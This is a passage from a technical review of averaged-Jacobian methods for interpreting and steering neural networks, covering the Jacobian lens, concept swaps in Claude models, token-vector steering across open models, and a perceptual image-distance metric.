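The mean sensitivity matrix therefore suits an attacker who wants to disturb a network and doesn't care how, and the batch objective for universal image perturbations works on the same principle. Steering needs a consistent effect, so the averaged Jacobian suits it better. Ayyub's 32-prompt version of Power Steering in effect used the averaged Jacobian, since a sum of Jacobians has the same singular vectors as their mean.

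Averaging shrinks inconsistent effects but rarely cancels them exactly. If a push moves the output by 5 on every prompt, but in unrelated directions from one prompt to the next, the average response will typically have a length of 0.5 over 100 prompts and 0.16 over 1,000.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, they compute

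J̄ = mean of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t),

where h(t) is the residual stream at that layer and token position t, and h_final(t′) is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The mean covers both positions and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. The researchers average because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that prompt uses the concept for.

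To read an activation, they multiply it by J̄ and then apply the model's own final normalisation, unembedding matrix and softmax. This gives a ranked list of words. The matrix also yields one vector for each token q in the vocabulary,

j_q = J̄ᵀ w_q,

where w_q is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, this token vector is the average gradient of q's score. Unlike a singular vector, it comes with a label and a definite sign, because a small push along j_q raises the score of q on average.

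The simplest intervention adds a multiple of a token vector to the residual stream, or removes the activation's component along it. The main experiments instead exchange one concept for another:

1. Take the token vectors of the two concepts as the columns of a matrix V.
2. Find the two coefficients that best reproduce the activation h as a mixture of these columns.
3. Swap the coefficients and add the resulting change to h, leaving everything perpendicular to the two vectors as it was.

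In one example, the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts of this kind, such replacements produced the intended answer on 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

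This is stronger evidence than a higher score for "ant" would be, since a token vector should promote its own token by construction. Swapping the intermediate concepts also took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers. This counts against the explanation that the vector for "spider" might contain part of the vector for "8", so that the swap replaces the answer directly.

A further test showed that swaps using the same vectors can work across different questions, though they often failed. One swap, for example, replaced France with China in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question, 76 of 192 swaps made the intended answer the model's first choice, and doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps between countries worked best, while swaps between number words worked poorly. Most failures occurred where the original concept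 was only weakly present along its token vector.

The researchers also split ordinary concept vectors, which they built from differences between mean activations much as CAA does. One part was the best approximation from a mixture of 16 or 25 token vectors, and the other was the remainder. They then repeated the swaps with each part:

| Vectors swapped | Naming an item the model has chosen: target in top five | Questions with an unspoken step: target comes first |
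|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part made from token vectors | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

The part made from token vectors contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vectors' variance in the naming task and 10 to 15 per cent in the other task. A small share of a vector can account for much of its effect, as with the sharp part of a CAA vector, which Azizi and colleagues found harmful.

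Averaged over only ten prompts, the Jacobian lens found unspoken intermediate concepts more reliably than two older lenses, and adding more prompts improved it modestly. Taking the median of each matrix entry instead of the mean gave similar results.

### Why consistent directions survive

The mean of several Jacobians may not resemble any of them. For example, diag(10, 1) and diag(1, 10) each have a clear top singular direction, but their mean is diag(5.5, 5.5), which stretches all directions equally. Ostrow and colleagues prove a similar result for many matrices that share the same singular vectors and the same steeply falling singular values, with the values matched to the vectors at random for each prompt. As the number of prompts grows, all the singular values of the mean approach a single number. In four open language models, the mean's singular values and singular vectors also differed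 visibly from those of the individual Jacobians.

Ostrow and colleagues use finite-time Lyapunov exponents to explain what the mean keeps. These exponents measure how fast small disturbances grow in a system that changes over time, and here layers take the place of time. If the Jacobian across T layers has a singular value σ, its exponent is (log σ)/T. A singular value of 100 across 20 layers gives about 0.23, or growth of 26 per cent per layer. The usual Lyapunov exponent is the limit as T goes to infinity, which does not exist for a network with a fixed number of layers.

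Growth alone does not decide which directions lead in the average. Let K be the Jacobian from a token's activation at the source layer to the final activation a certain number of tokens later. That number is the lag. The length of J̄v is then the product of three factors, shown here for two invented directions:

| Factor | Meaning | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, a | Mean length of Kv over prompts and lags | 10 | 2 |
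| Lag coherence, ρ_τ | Fraction of that length left after averaging Kv over lags within each prompt | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Context coherence, ρ_c | Fraction of the remaining length left after averaging over prompts | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Length of J̄v | Product of the factors | 1.0 | 1.62 |

The averaged Jacobian ranks B above A, even though A has five times the magnitude. Its top singular value is

σ₁(J̄) = max of ρ_c(v) ρ_τ(v) a(v) over all unit vectors v.

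A document's topic should have high lag coherence because it affects many later tokens in much the same way, while a word's grammatical type should have low lag coherence because its effect changes from one token to the next. Context coherence falls when an earlier instruction changes what a concept implies, such as an instruction to read every statement as its opposite.

This formula is an identity, so it holds for any network and does not show that real models contain directions with high coherence. Ostrow and colleagues also analyse Jacobians with a shared part and a part specific to each prompt. If the prompt-specific parts send the same push in unrelated directions, averaging shrinks them. Wedin's bound then implies that the mean's leading directions are close to the shared ones, if what remains of the prompt-specific parts is small compared with the gaps between the shared singular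 values.

They tested the theory on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. For each model, they fitted an averaged Jacobian from the middle layer to the last on 512 Wikipedia articles, covering lags of 1 to 128 tokens. They took its top 50 right singular vectors and measured the three factors on 80 passages of other kinds, including news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes.

All three factors fell steadily with rank, and the singular vectors were more coherent than random directions in every model. The directions along which activations vary most, found by principal component analysis, had surprisingly large magnitudes. In Qwen3-14B, their magnitudes matched those of the singular vectors after the fifth direction.

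Singular vectors maximise the product of the factors on the text used to fit them, so a high product on that text would prove little. The ranking also holds on new passages from other kinds of English text. However, the measurements use Jacobian-vector products, so they describe only arbitrarily small pushes. Ostrow and colleagues did not test what the models write when the singular vectors are added to their activations.

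A small, more controlled experiment used two-layer transformers trained to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. When the variables differed only in how long they persisted, the singular vectors corresponded to them in the predicted order in every run. When the variables differed in how fast they cycled through their values, the order matched the prediction in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second.

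In a third version, the preceding token indicated whether a variable's displayed value had the opposite meaning. When a variable's meaning flipped half the time, an ideal predictor would have zero context coherence, but the transformers' was much higher. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may learn to process context-dependent information the same way in every context. If so, averaging can still preserve a concept whose meaning depends on context.

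The theory concerns singular vectors, whereas the swaps on Claude used token vectors. A short formula connects them. If σᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ are the singular values and vectors of J̄, then

j_q = Σᵢ σᵢ (uᵢ·w_q) vᵢ.

A token vector has the same form as the loss gradient in a single-image attack. Each singular direction contributes to it in proportion to the singular value times the overlap between the direction's output and the token's row of the unembedding matrix. If v₁ and v₂ have singular values of 10 and 1 and overlaps of 0.1 and 0.9, they contribute 1.0 and 0.9, so the token vector lies almost midway between them. Token vectors may therefore steer well even if v₁ alone does not.

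### Steering with token vectors

The widest test of token vectors covers 19 open language models from five families, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computed each model's averaged Jacobian from 256 passages of 128 tokens. They then took 16 new prompts and added the vectors of 300 words, one at a time, at nearly every token position in a layer about halfway through the model. Each added vector was as long as a typical activation at that layer, almost three times the relative size that Ayyub chose for Power Steering.

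In 18 of the models, steering made the intended word the top prediction among 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100 per cent of words. The exception was Qwen3-8B, at 52 per cent, but steering at a layer about three quarters of the way through the model raised this to 98.7 per cent.

Murphy and Brostow also predicted how a push towards one word would change the scores of others. To first order, a push towards word s should change the score of word t in proportion to the inner product of t's vector and the unit vector along s's vector. Steering towards "dog" should raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They compared these predictions with the measured changes, after subtracting the average change for each push and each candidate word. The mean rank correlation was 0.70, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 when they shuffled the words.

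The side effects are better evidence for the linear theory than the success rate, because a very strong push towards a word could make it the top prediction even if the theory described everything else badly. A rank correlation shows only that the predicted changes were in roughly the right order, not that their sizes were right. The test also measured the model's predictions on fixed passages, so it does not show whether the model could still write sensible text under such a large push.

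Averaging is justified here because, of all small pushes of a given length, the one along j_q raises q's score most on average, however much the individual Jacobians differ. But a push that raises the score on average can still lower it on many prompts. If it raises the score by 3 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the mean change is still an increase of 1. Murphy and Brostow report success by word rather than by prompt, so their figures are not directly comparable with CAA's anti-steer rates.

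Token vectors from one model can steer another. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between two models' token vectors using 6,000 words, then used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words. When applied halfway through the receiving model, the transferred vectors made the intended word the top candidate 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with 98.2 per cent for the receiving model's own vectors.

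In another test, they rotated vectors from four language models into Qwen3-VL-2B, which also accepts images. They gave the model a picture of two dogs side by side and changed the image patches on one side by adding the vector for another object minus the vector for "dog". The model reported the new object on that side alone in 92 per cent of tests. Vectors transferred between language models and image classifiers trained without text were much weaker, with 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

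### Misleading top directions in Gemma-4-31B

The singular vectors of an averaged Jacobian, like those of a single Jacobian, depend on how one measures the output change. Before computing the logits, a language model normalises its final activation and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number, called a gain. In Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, some gains are about 30 times smaller than others, so a large change in a coordinate with a small gain may hardly affect the logits.

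For example, suppose one push changes a coordinate by 1, and a second push changes another coordinate by 10. If the gains on these coordinates are 1 and 1/30, they scale the changes to 1 and about 0.33, so the first push matters more.

In exploratory tests on Gemma-4-31B, measuring the output change by its Euclidean length before the gains were applied made a few directions appear to account for almost all of it, but steering along them had little effect. Including the gains removed these spurious directions, and leaving out just eight coordinates had almost the same result. Murphy and Brostow avoid the problem by including the gains in their token vectors.

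Measuring the change in the logits was still misleading in early layers, because the top directions there made tiny changes to a huge number of tokens, many of which the model would almost never write. The tests therefore gave more weight to tokens to which the model assigned higher probability, similar to the Fisher metric. With this weighting, an ordinary singular value decomposition could no longer find the best directions, but in the middle layers the search reached almost identical directions from three starting points.

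Some of the resulting directions changed the text in ways a reader could describe. At layer 30, the top direction made the text more personal, British and old-fashioned with one sign, and more like business writing with the other. Given the start of an entry about an English village, the model wrote about an ancient manor and its lords in the first case and about new homes and businesses in the second. The next direction shifted the text between casual, sometimes childish language and academic and legal prose. These descriptions come from reading a limited number of samples, but they suggest that leading directions may control broad features of a text, and that one direction can combine features as different as British spelling and emotional language.

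### Discarding low-ranked directions

Singular vectors can also be used to filter activations. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) computed an averaged Jacobian at two layers of Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. They kept each activation's components along the top 1,536 right singular vectors and discarded the rest. They expected the kept components to represent meaning more clearly because they have more influence on the output.

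To test this, they trained simple classifiers to recognise properties such as a text's topic or sentiment from a few of the activation's coordinates. On a benchmark of 36 tasks, the classifiers were more accurate on the filtered activations than on the originals at both layers, whether they kept 768, 1,152, 1,536 or 1,792 directions. On a second benchmark with 113 datasets, filtering made no clear difference at layer 12 and helped slightly at layer 20. When they trained sparse autoencoders on the filtered activations, most of the advantage disappeared.

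They compared the filtered activations only with the originals. Also discarding the same number of random directions, or of the directions along which activations vary least, would test whether the improvement comes from the Jacobian's ranking. Their ranking also uses Euclidean length measured before the final gains are applied, so it could contain spurious directions like those in Gemma-4-31B.

The discarded directions still affected the model's predictions. On a scale where 1 is the unmodified model's performance and 0 is its performance with the activation set to zero, the filtered activation scored 0.95 at layer 12 and 0.92 at layer 20. Part of this loss may come from directions with large effects that cancel out when averaged, like v in the opening example. The mean sensitivity matrix would rank such directions higher. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues also note that a direction with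 little average effect may matter in particular contexts. They did not test any of the singular vectors for steering.

### A sensitivity matrix for comparing images

Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, also call their method a Jacobian lens, but they average JᵀJ instead of J. They want to measure how different two images look to a person. The direction in which a change moves the network's output does not matter for this task, so opposite responses should not cancel.

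The experiment uses DINOv2-S, an image network trained without human ratings of image quality. The network divides a picture into patches and represents each one by 384 numbers. For each patch, J is the Jacobian of the network's final summary of the whole image with respect to the patch's 384 numbers after the first of 12 layers. The method estimates the mean of JᵀJ by drawing a random vector r at the output, computing g = Jᵀr by backpropagation, and averaging ggᵀ over many draws and images. The fit uses 100 unlabelled photographs and takes 35 seconds on one graphics card.

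The top 64 eigenvectors account for 76.5 per cent of the total squared sensitivity. To compare two images, Saini and colleagues subtract the activations of matching patches, project each difference onto the space of these eigenvectors, and combine the lengths of the projections over all patches. On TID2013, a collection of distorted pictures, this raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.784 to 0.850. The full method also blurs colour detail beforehand and adds a term for the change in the network's output. Weighting all 64 directions equally worked better than weighting them by sensitivity, so the choice of subspace mattered more than the order of the directions in it.

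The subspace changed little when Saini and colleagues repeated the fit with new crops and new random vectors. Its overlap with the original was 0.962, which corresponds to a typical angle of about 11 degrees between the two. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 0.167 for random ones of this size. In tests with a slightly different output, the subspace fitted to ten photographs had an overlap of 0.877 with the one fitted to all 100.

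They also fitted a subspace to one image at a time, which gives a rare measurement of how closely a single input agrees with the average. The median overlap with the standard subspace was 0.72. But two ways of fitting a subspace to the same image overlapped by only 0.69, so estimation error could explain much of the disagreement, rather than real differences between images.

These figures are for a 64-dimensional subspace, and its individual eigenvectors may be less stable. Rotating the eigenvectors within the subspace doesn't change any image distance, but it could change the effect of a steering method that adds one particular vector.
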